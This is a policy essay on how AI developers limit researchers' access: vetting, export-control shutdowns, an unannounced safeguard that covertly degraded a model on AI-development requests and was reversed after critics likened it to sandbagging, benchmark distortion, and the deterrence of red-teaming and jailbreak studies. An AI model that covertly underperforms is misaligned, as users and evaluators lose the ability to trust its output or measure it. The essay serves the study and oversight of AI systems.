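A government can also withdraw access. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The company switched both models off for everybody, presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality in that time.

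The order came after red-teaming by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a possible jailbreak that made Fable reveal information about software security flaws. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, later discussed the matter with US officials. People close to the matter said that agencies within the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch only days before.

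Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same thing. The order didn't cover OpenAI's models. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models, according to the longer version of an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press (2026). Other researchers could have checked this by sending the same prompts to Fable and its rivals, but Fable was offline.

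The shutdown lasted about 18 days. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that Fable was still unavailable on 26 June. Anthropic restored it in July. Also on 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, to a small group of partners that the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI described this as temporary and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

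A promise from Anthropic never to suspend good-faith researchers would not have helped anyone in June, because the company had to obey the government's order. Foreign researchers could not have kept their access through good conduct or proof of their credentials, because the order was based on nationality. Anthropic also reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier of its programme, in collaboration with the government.

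### Weighing the case for vetting

Vetting gives developers a middle option between releasing a dangerous capability to everyone and withholding it. OpenAI can give a few thousand people whose identities it knows access to a model that helps find and exploit software flaws. If one of them misuses the model, OpenAI can identify and remove that person, who can't easily return under another name.

Access by permission also spares red teamers some false alarms, because a developer that already knows who they are doesn't have to judge them by their prompts alone. In the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher described how Anthropic's safeguards blocked his work one morning and the company approved him about three hours later. He thought the block had been correct, given the information the system had about him at the time.

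It is harder to say how much misuse the vetting prevents. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks won't stop all of it. An identity check confirms a person's name and perhaps an employer, but it can't establish good intentions. So monitoring after approval probably matters as much as the initial vetting.

The checks also turn away people who seem qualified. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI repeatedly rejected them even though its identity-checking contractor had accepted their documents. OpenAI's support staff said they could do nothing. This is one unverified account, but it matches OpenAI's rules, under which support can't overturn a rejection or give details of the checks.

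Secrecy makes cheating harder, as it does with enforcement thresholds, but OpenAI could still tell applicants whether it rejected them because of their identity, their country or their planned work. They could then correct an honest mistake or look for another model, and a fraudster would learn little about how the checks work.

Any approval process involves choosing who gets access, which raises a separate worry about favouritism. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The process tends to be less visible for more capable models. Anthropic handpicked the companies that could use its Mythos Preview model in April. When OpenAI gave a small group of testers full use of Astra's hacking abilities in September, it declined to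 name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

Well-connected applicants seem to have an advantage. Both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organisations, and AppSec Santa guessed from early approvals that Anthropic favoured people with public work tied to an organisation. That may be reasonable, since a reviewer can check a conference talk more easily than an applicant's description of herself. But it excludes newcomers without such work, unless a university or another institution can vouch for them.

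None of this is evidence that developers use vetting to keep out critics. The people who complained in the two forum threads mostly blamed a bug, and none of them said they had criticised OpenAI beforehand. If OpenAI and Anthropic published how many applications they reject, why, and from what kinds of applicant, outsiders could start to check for bias. They could learn more by comparing pairs of applicants with similar credentials, only one of whom had published something the company disliked.

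## Weakening the model without closing the account

A researcher who passes every check and keeps her account can still get worse answers than other customers. A developer can enforce its terms one request at a time, by refusing to answer or by switching to a weaker model and telling the user. It can also deliberately make an answer less useful without telling the user, while still presenting it under the name of the model she chose.

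| | What comes back | What the user can tell | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | That the developer blocked the request, and sometimes why | Count it separately |
| Visible fallback | An answer from a weaker model | Which model answered | Leave it out of the stronger model's score |
| Unannounced degradation | A weakened answer | Nothing, unless she notices a drop in quality | Nothing reliable |

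Most users can judge an answer by whether it solves their problem, but a researcher measuring how good the model's answers are doesn't know beforehand how good they should be.

### The passage in Fable 5's system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it has extra safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes the launch announcement. In it, Anthropic promised to send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and to tell users whenever this happened.

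The announcement's list left out a fourth category, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of the passage, which was part of Section 1.5. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models). Its examples were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for spreading training across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Fable would not fall back to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

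Anthropic named three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. Steering vectors are numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal calculations as it runs, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters, so the developer can make a weakened variant for flagged requests with little compute. Under the last two methods, a tester would in effect be studying a different model.

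Such changes can have side effects. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company treated as possible signs of distress in the model. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase those signs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes another part of the original passage, in which Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended loss of effectiveness. Outsiders could hardly check that expectation without knowing which answers the safeguard had affected.

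Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An organisation in that group could have a much higher share of its traffic affected. If the group sent 1% of all traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, the safeguard would weaken the model for about 3% of the group's requests. If the group sent only 0.1% of traffic, the figure would be about 30%. Anthropic didn't publish the group's share of traffic.

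### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called the policy "appalling". In his newsletter, he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". "Misaligned" usually describes a model that works against the people it is supposed to serve, and it fits quite well here. Safety researchers build tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms while appearing to try. Anthropic planned to produce much the same effect, so a tester who caught Fable sandbagging could not have told whether its training or the safeguard was the cause.

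Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". He thought it gave credibility to people who say AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would advance anyway and Anthropic would gain power. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes his proposal that the company with the top model should not use it for frontier work, while everyone else should have access. Howard claimed that the frontier could not then advance, "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His rule would still stop the leader from using its own model to extend its lead, which Anthropic's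 policy allowed.

Many safety researchers use Claude to write code for their experiments, and that code can look a lot like frontier development. Someone who studies interpretability (how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour) may train her own models and run them across many chips. Someone testing a new form of safety training may use the same software as someone trying to make a model more powerful. After the release, some safety researchers said that they couldn't tell whether the safeguard would affect their work, and that they were reluctant to use Fable for it.

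Suppose an outside safety researcher asks Fable to program a new method for making models more honest, and the safeguard weakens the code in a way she doesn't spot. The method fails and she abandons it, although there was nothing wrong with the idea. If Fable had refused, she would have lost an afternoon and then used something else.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic's main reason for the restriction was that Fable might help other developers build systems as risky as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. The concern may be sincere, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, and under this policy it decides whose safeguards are good enough.

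Anthropic also wanted to enforce the no-competition clause in its terms. A contract mainly restrains people who intend to keep it, whereas a classifier can also obstruct those who don't. After the backlash, a company spokesperson also cited national security, telling Fortune that Claude should not help foreign adversaries improve their own chips and so erode the American lead. That concern has little bearing on a university's interpretability experiment.

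Anthropic could block a request openly for these reasons. Its developer-relations account explained the secrecy in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It wrote that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. If a rival sees a notice every time the classifier flags a request, it can reword the request until the notice disappears. Anthropic then has to catch many variations, and it catches more harmless requests as a result. A rival learns much less from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner, "with very few false positives".

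The argument is plausible, but hiding the safeguard has a drawback that Anthropic didn't mention in its statement. Users can't report a false positive they never see, so Anthropic would lose a source of corrections and outsiders would have to take its word that errors were rare. Anthropic also chose visible safeguards for hacking and biology, where someone who got past them could do more immediate harm. That is odd, because if hiding a safeguard made it work so much better, those subjects would seem to need it more. Lambert asked at the time why AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier as hacking and biology.

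### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told reporters. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to match and noted the change at the front. The revised passage doesn't estimate how much traffic the new safeguard affects. On 12 June the US government's export order took Fable offline until July.

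Anthropic warned that the change might produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Its visible safeguards were already crude in places. That Wednesday, a writer at Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?" A reader of Lambert's next post, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, complained that Fable had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. That report is unverified, but a broader classifier would make this kind of mistake.

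Lambert still disliked the restriction, though he wrote that he could now test Fable in his own work and know when he was restricted. He had lost more trust in Anthropic over its silence than he would have over a restriction. Mowshowitz similarly finds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable but made a serious mistake in how it first did so. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. The reversal also did not address Howard's complaint, since Anthropic could still use its best model for work it restricted for everyone else.

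### One score, several explanations

An invented example shows how much hidden degradation can distort a measurement. A researcher gives Fable 1,000 machine-learning tasks, and the full model would solve 80% of them. A hidden safeguard weakens the model on 300 of the tasks, and it solves only half of those. The full model solves 560 of the other 700, so she counts 710 successes and publishes a score of 71% instead of 80%.

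The researcher doesn't know how many requests the safeguard degraded. Even if someone told her that the weakened model solves half its tasks, her result could have come from very different models.

| Requests degraded | Solved by the weakened model | Solved by the full model | Full model's real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 710 of 1,000 | 71% |
| 100 | 50 | 660 of 900 | 73% |
| 300 | 150 | 560 of 700 | 80% |
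| 500 | 250 | 460 of 500 | 92% |

A bigger test would reduce the error due to chance, but it wouldn't tell her which row she is in. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone would rarely move her score by more than about three percentage points, but the rows differ by as much as 21 points. She might also rank Fable below a rival that scored 75%, even though the full model is better.

Secretly weakening a model can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a researcher is testing whether Fable can hide a flaw in another model's training code. A weakened Fable may fail for lack of skill, and she would then report that Fable lacks a dangerous ability that the full model has.

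She could try to detect the safeguard by sending each task twice, once in wording that makes it look unrelated to AI development. But the changed wording might make the task easier or harder, and disguising a request to avoid a safeguard could breach the terms.

With visible fallback, the same 300 answers are labelled as coming from Opus 4.8. She removes them and finds that Fable solved 560 of the remaining 700 tasks, or 80%. This is Fable's true rate on all 1,000 tasks in the example because the flagged tasks were as hard as the others, but real flagged tasks may be harder or easier.

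Anthropic published a real case in Fable's system card. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. A safeguard triggered in 20.9% of Fable's trials, and Opus 4.8 completed the rest of the task. Fable and Mythos have the same parameters, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that Fable was a slightly worse model.

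If Fable matched Mythos's 88% in the trials without a fallback, the trials with a fallback must have averaged about 70%, well below Opus 4.8's score on the whole set. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or changing models partway through may have lowered the scores. If the tasks were harder, excluding them would make Fable look better than it is. So a researcher should also report how many tasks she excluded and the score with them included, which describes what ordinary customers get.

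### How the safeguard works in later models

Anthropic kept the restriction in later models. The safeguard applies to a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training, chip design and low-level code for some non-standard chips, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have a classifier for frontier language-model work, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In its published benchmarks for Opus 5.5, Anthropic left the safeguards on and let the older Opus 5 finish any flagged tasks of this kind. It acknowledged that fallbacks had probably lowered some scores.

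Users of Claude's apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API blocks the request by default and returns a category, which for this safeguard is "frontier_llm". Programmers can choose to have another model answer instead.

A researcher has to read these labels carefully to keep her data clean. The API reports a refusal as a successful request with no content, so a carelessly written script could record the empty reply as an answer, which a deception test might count as honest behaviour. If she has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those turns lack the marker that shows a switch between models, so she has to check which model produced each reply. Some replies contain text from both models, because the fallback model can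 continue an answer that the first model began.

The classifiers also scan files, search results and everything else the model reads. If a researcher runs a deception test that takes place in a fictional AI company, a document she planted could trigger a fallback even if her question had nothing to do with training models.

Another category of refusal affects deception research more directly. Anthropic refuses requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, such as a request to fill in a scratchpad before answering. Researchers often use scratchpads to see how a model decides whether to deceive someone. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these refusals and tells users to change the prompt, so a researcher may have to alter her experiment to get any result.

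Anthropic charges for refusals in both categories even when the model has produced no output, and says it does so to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards. It justifies the charge by saying that false positives were lowest in these categories and biology as of September 2026, but it gives no figures. It acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the frontier category. As with red teamers, a low error rate across all customers could hide a high one for AI researchers.

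Anthropic has not published a way for AI researchers to get an exemption. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions the verification programmes for life scientists and security specialists but none for AI researchers, and the help page offers them only a feedback form. Anthropic may still make private exceptions.

Lambert asked in June for a programme that would give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. He saw no good reason to exclude them, and thought Anthropic could address its concern about control by checking its customers' identities. Identity checks would address only part of that concern, because an academic with no wish to compete with Anthropic could still use Fable to improve a training method and publish it, and Anthropic's rivals could then use the method. A programme limited to measuring models and studying how they work would avoid much of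 this problem, although some interpretability research would still produce methods that rivals could use.

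## Why a rarely used power still deters

Few suspensions are known, possibly because many researchers avoid the tests most likely to get them suspended. The low number therefore doesn't show that researchers can safely ignore the rules and so have less need for exemptions.

### One researcher's decision

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to run a jailbreak study on a closed model. The study is worth V to her, and she thinks the developer will suspend her for it with probability p. If suspended, she would lose L, which is usually much larger than V because it includes the later work she planned to do with the account. Her expected loss is p times L, so she goes ahead only if p is less than V/L.

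In this invented example, a study is worth 10 to a researcher and keeping the account is worth 500, so the researcher will accept a risk of suspension of up to 2%. A hundred researchers face the same choice, and the true risk is 1%. They would all go ahead if they knew this, but 60 believe the risk is above 2% and hold back. The other 40 run their studies and can expect 0.4 suspensions between them. There is about a two-in-three chance that the developer suspends none of the 40.

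The 60 who held back gave up studies worth 600 in total to avoid an expected loss of 300. The developer didn't have to threaten them or even know who they were.

Someone who only counted suspensions could not distinguish this from a situation in which the true risk is 0.4%, everyone knows it, and all 100 studies go ahead.

| Invented situation | True risk | Studies run | Expected suspensions | Studies never done |
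|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most researchers overestimate the risk | 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Everybody knows the risk | 0.4% | 100 | 0.4 | 0 |

A low number of suspensions can't show whether deterrence is weak or strong. Finding out requires asking researchers who decided against a study why they did so.

V also measures only what the study is worth to the researcher. A flaw in ChatGPT might affect millions of people, but finding it may earn her a single paper. She can therefore reasonably turn down a study even when its benefit to everyone else would easily justify the risk to her.

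### What the simple model leaves out

A researcher has very little evidence for estimating p. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, and Anthropic's table of bans doesn't show how many of the banned users were researchers. One person could reasonably guess 0.1% and another 10%. Even if the guesses were right on average, the people who guessed high would hold back. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* traces this idea to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose 1978 theory describes a chilling effect as an "act of deterrence" in which fear and uncertainty play a central part.

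Researchers correct these guesses slowly through experience. If the true risk of suspension were 2% per study, a researcher would still have a 36% chance of finishing 50 studies without one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of a lower risk. To rule out a 2% risk with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 150 comparable studies in a row without a suspension, and they would have to tell each other about them. People who hold back don't find out whether they would have been suspended. A warning can raise their estimates further, so OpenAI's emails about o1 could have put people off even if it never closed an account over them.

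Researchers also lose time to unclear rules before anyone enforces them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a planned test of the systems websites use to check visitors' ages. Participants would have worn simple disguises and shown the systems various identity cards. The team expected the main legal problem to be America's anti-hacking law and designed the study to avoid it. Working with a legal clinic, they found that anti-fraud laws were the bigger obstacle, because they would be giving the systems false information. Deception tests on AI models also rely on false identities and invented documents, so a careful researcher might worry about the same laws.

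Most researchers also deal with a developer more than once. A 1% risk of losing an account per study becomes about 18% over 20 studies, so regular red teaming is much riskier than a single experiment. The researcher may also want research credits, vetted access or a job from the same company later, and she could lose its goodwill even if she keeps her account.

In the model, her only alternative is to do nothing, but she can usually pick a safer topic. Suppose she could run a harmless study worth 9 with no risk of suspension. The jailbreak study is then worth only 1 more than the alternative, so the highest risk she will accept is 0.2%. The true risk is 1%, so she should choose the harmless study even if she knows that figure. She still publishes as many papers as before, and nobody can tell from her output that the developer's rules affected it.

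Well-known researchers can accept more risk because they are more likely to get their accounts back. A famous professor who expects the developer to apologise within a day might put her loss at 20, so she would accept a risk of up to 50%. A student with no contacts, who expects to lose the full 500, would accept at most 2%.

| Invented researcher | What the risky study gains her | What a suspension costs her | Highest risk she will accept |
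|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the account | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Has a safe study worth 9 available | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Can do most later work on other models | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Expects to get the account back quickly | 10 | 20 | 50% |

### What AI researchers have described

Several observations from Longpre and colleagues' informal discussions match the model's predictions. They found that many researchers wait for somebody else to go first and then stay within the limits of that precedent. Suspending one prominent tester could therefore stop a number of unannounced studies.

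They also describe researchers choosing less important problems because they are unsure how companies or the research community will react. For example, a researcher might avoid offensive or dangerous prompts, or test a model's text but not its images or its use of software tools. The neglected tests could be more useful, since a model that can operate other software can do more damage than one that only writes.

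Longpre and colleagues say that researchers often don't know whether to publish their findings, their methods or the working exploit, and that some share their results only with close contacts. This delays publication, especially of the most sensitive findings, and makes the work harder to reproduce. Fear of the developer is one explanation, but a responsible researcher would hesitate to publish a working attack even if her account were safe.

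The group also had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's research programmes, while applicants without contacts might never hear back. Expectations varied widely about basic matters, such as whether to notify a company before publishing, and people without contacts have fewer people to ask.

Some difficulties would remain even if developers never suspended anyone. Researchers want to test the products that millions of people use, but rigorous work often requires access to a model's internal calculations or to a version that doesn't change during the study, and developers of closed models rarely provide either.

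As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, these discussions left out people who had been deterred, which probably makes deterrence look weaker than it is. But the discussions may also overstate it, because Longpre and colleagues were arguing for new protections, and researchers who had never worried about their accounts had less reason to join. They don't say how many people reported each problem. The discussions are good evidence that some researchers changed their work, but they can't show how common this was. OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their rules since then.

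### The NYU Ad Observatory

Social media companies faced this dispute before AI developers did. In August 2021, Facebook (now Meta) closed the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who studied political advertising and misinformation at New York University.

Laura Edelson's team at NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy helped create Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the ads Facebook showed them and information about how advertisers had targeted those ads. Edelson (2021), in *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, told Congress that the extension had 16,000 volunteers. The volunteers' data showed that Facebook's political ad archive was missing more than 100,000 ads.

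In October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that Edelson and McCoy stop using the extension and take down their earlier results. Researchers, journalism organisations and civil society groups protested, according to *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the pair. Facebook left the accounts open until 3 August 2021, when it closed them hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

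Facebook didn't block the extension, a choice that The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, found strange. Volunteers could keep sending the team the ads they saw. But the researchers had used their personal accounts to access the Ad Library API and CrowdTangle, two Facebook data services, for other work. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend investigations into Facebook's role in spreading vaccine misinformation and distrust in elections, and in the violence at the Capitol. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the team also lost access.

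The suspension therefore cost the researchers much more than the project in dispute, which survived.

Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reports the company's claim that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles. Carroll (2021), in *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, quotes the company as saying it had tried for months to give the researchers the access they wanted in a way that protected privacy. Edelson answered that the names belonged to advertisers, whose ads Facebook treats as public. She added that security engineers at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had examined the extension and found no privacy concerns.

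Facebook also suggested that an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had required it to act. The agency told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then withdrew the claim, Euronews (2021) reported.

Privacy explains why Facebook objected to the extension, but it doesn't fully explain the penalty, because closing the researchers' accounts didn't stop the extension from collecting data. The timing makes it plausible that Facebook was reacting to the study of 6 January, but it may instead have lost patience after threatening the researchers for almost ten months.

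Edelson told Congress she believed that Facebook wanted to make an example of her team and "chill other researchers". Soon after the suspension, she and McCoy wrote that people planning similar projects were "now pulling back". They didn't say who or how many, and they had an interest in showing that the suspension had done wider harm. But The Markup, which ran a similar project, publicly condemned the suspension and restated its commitment to investigative work. Such a response may be easier for a newsroom than for a graduate student.

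### Surveys of people in similar positions

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists about threats from companies' lawyers and from criminals. Of those who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, including some who had never received one. Some had dropped a story or a line of research.

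These results are consistent if fear has more effect before a project than after it. A lawyer's letter often arrives when the researcher has already done most of the work, so she would gain little by giving up. Someone choosing a new project can avoid the danger by picking another subject. The comments also suggest that support matters. Some people retracted because they had no lawyer or employer to defend them, while in other cases an employer decided to retract to avoid a lawsuit.

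Doe and Whittaker recruited volunteers with an announcement about threats, which probably attracted people who had experienced them. People who had left the field out of fear were presumably less likely to see it. The 44% figure also covers fear of violence, since the question didn't separate legal threats from criminal ones. Most researchers would rather lose a ChatGPT account than face a lawsuit or a criminal gang, so the figure may be too high for AI research. But a developer can close an account much more easily than it can bring a lawsuit, so the milder penalty is more likely.

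In 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers about the effects of X, formerly Twitter, withdrawing free academic access to its data, Sheila Dang reported for Reuters. The researchers had cancelled 30 projects, 47 projects had stalled, and 27 researchers had changed platforms, according to Digital Watch's *X policies challenge social media researchers*.

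It is less clear how much of this was due to fear. Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, writes that most of the researchers who changed or dropped studies cited fear of a lawsuit. X had recently sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports on hate speech, though a judge later dismissed the case. Dang's report instead attributes the cancellations to X's policies, and lists as a separate finding that a majority of respondents feared lawsuits. The loss of data is probably the main explanation, since Samuel also notes that access can now cost more than $42,000 a month. The survey is better evidence of how losing access affects research than of how the threat of losing it does.

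Enforcement against people who study extremism seems to be common. In an online survey by Aaron Zelin, up to 60% said that technology platforms had removed their accounts or material they had posted or stored. He blames this partly on automated moderation. These researchers collect terrorist propaganda, so a filter can easily misclassify them as extremists, much as an AI developer's classifier can flag a red teamer as an attacker. His figure doesn't measure how many researchers avoided certain material to protect their accounts.

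Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices* measured avoidance more directly, though it concerned governments rather than companies. It reports that 20% of the American researchers it surveyed had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29% in states with laws against teaching so-called divisive concepts. Some academics do change topics under pressure, but a state legislature has powers over a public university that OpenAI lacks.

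A similar survey of AI researchers could ask whether, in the past year, they had dropped or changed a test of a closed model because they worried about losing their accounts, and what they did instead. It would need to include people who have never published such a test, or it would miss those the rules deterred most.

### When the leverage disappears

There is a good case that developers have less hold over outside research than this suggests. Longpre and colleagues themselves wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. If researchers know that a developer almost never suspends anyone for testing, and expect this to continue, their estimate of p falls below the threshold and the leverage disappears. For that to happen in the example, every researcher would have to believe the risk was under 2%.

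Lax enforcement hadn't reassured researchers by 2024, when Longpre and colleagues wrote that many were tentative about red teaming OpenAI's models. Researchers can't see most enforcement decisions, and OpenAI's terms let the company start enforcing a rule it had ignored. A reliable warning before any suspension would reassure them more, because a researcher could begin a study and stop if warned, risking the study but not the account.

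Outside researchers also keep publishing critical findings. By March 2024 they had shown that some safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. If most researchers had been too afraid to test closed models, this work would have been much rarer.

The public may also lose less than the number of abandoned studies suggests. When 40 groups test the same jailbreak, results from another 60 might add little. Deterrence does more harm if the people who hold back would have asked different questions. A speaker of a less common language may notice a failure that none of the 40 groups could find, and she is among the most likely to hold back if she has no contacts at the company. The published studies may not cover such failures, since many come from the well-connected laboratories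 that Klyman and colleagues described.

A researcher loses less from a suspension if she can switch to another model. If she could do nine-tenths of her later work on open-weight models, her loss would fall from 500 to 50 and she would accept a 20% risk of suspension. A developer has no leverage over someone who can do all of her work elsewhere. This is realistic for a researcher who has the hardware and is inventing a general method of attack or studying how models represent facts. But someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers has to test ChatGPT, so neither open-weight models nor another developer's models would help her. Several developers also have similar rules. Digital Watch notes that researchers who left X for other platforms could collect only limited data there.

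Researchers can sometimes study a company's product without needing its permission. Ad Observer continued because its data came from volunteers. Samuel describes newer projects based on the same principle, including Junkipedia, a collection of social media data that many organisations share. AI researchers could ask ChatGPT users to donate their conversations. OpenAI couldn't stop the donations by closing the researchers' accounts, so it would lose its leverage over research into how people use the product. But a researcher who needs to send the model hundreds of carefully varied prompts would still need an account, or volunteers willing to risk theirs.

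Public protest has led Anthropic to reverse some decisions. It gave up its hidden safeguard in Fable 5 within two days of the release and restored Belo's access after about 15 hours. A researcher who can count on a quick reversal has little to fear from a suspension, because she would lose access for only a few hours. To count on that, she needs a large enough audience, a story she can tell without revealing a dangerous flaw, and a developer that cares about the criticism.

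Journalists widely covered Edelson and McCoy's suspension, senators objected, and a federal agency rejected one of Facebook's justifications, but eight weeks later Facebook still had not restored their accounts.

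## Safe harbours and legal limits on cutting researchers off

Edelson and McCoy would have been in a stronger position if Facebook had promised beforehand not to punish research like theirs, or if a law had prevented Facebook from punishing it.

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith under stated rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend or restrict accounts for such research (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both, because a developer that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing an account.

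### What each side would promise

Under the draft legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue researchers for getting around its technical protections and to treat their testing as authorised under anti-hacking law. It waives any terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research. If somebody else sues a researcher, the developer will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

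The technical safe harbour has weaker wording. The developer promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, so a classifier could still penalise one by mistake without the developer breaking its promise. But the developer also promises a transparent appeal, to restore accounts it has wrongly penalised, and not to limit research merely because the results may hurt the company.

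In return, researchers test only the systems that the developer has opened to testing, avoid other people's data, don't disrupt the service, and report flaws promptly. They also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Southen, who tested Midjourney and posted the results on the same day, would have had a problem with this last condition.

Longpre and colleagues take their definition of good faith from the US Justice Department, which wrote it for research on security flaws. The researcher must test only to find or fix a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to make things safer. They extend the definition to any behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally forbids users to elicit, such as hate speech or instructions for a crime.

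They think it most important that the developer not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta both offered security researchers some legal protection but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. A researcher who has embarrassed a company can't rely on such protection, because the company may decide that she doesn't qualify.

### Two ways to decide who counts as a researcher

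Longpre and colleagues suggest developers could let trusted outside organisations, such as universities and nonprofits, decide who gets access. Each organisation would receive API keys for its researchers. The developer could trace any misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme through which AI companies already give researchers computing credits.

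Under this design, a student with no contacts at OpenAI would only have to convince her own university. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might choose very few partners or leave out its critics. A university might also turn down the riskiest tests itself if one student's mistake could get everyone's keys revoked. The developer would then have the same leverage over the university that it now has over the student.

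The other design still lets the developer decide whom to admit but adds advance registration and an independent appeal. Before starting, the researcher tells the developer her name, API key, institution and colleagues, and which forbidden topics she will test and when. If a filter later flags an account, the developer checks whether its owner registered and may suspend her if she didn't. If she did, it checks whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether the flagged prompts fit her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.

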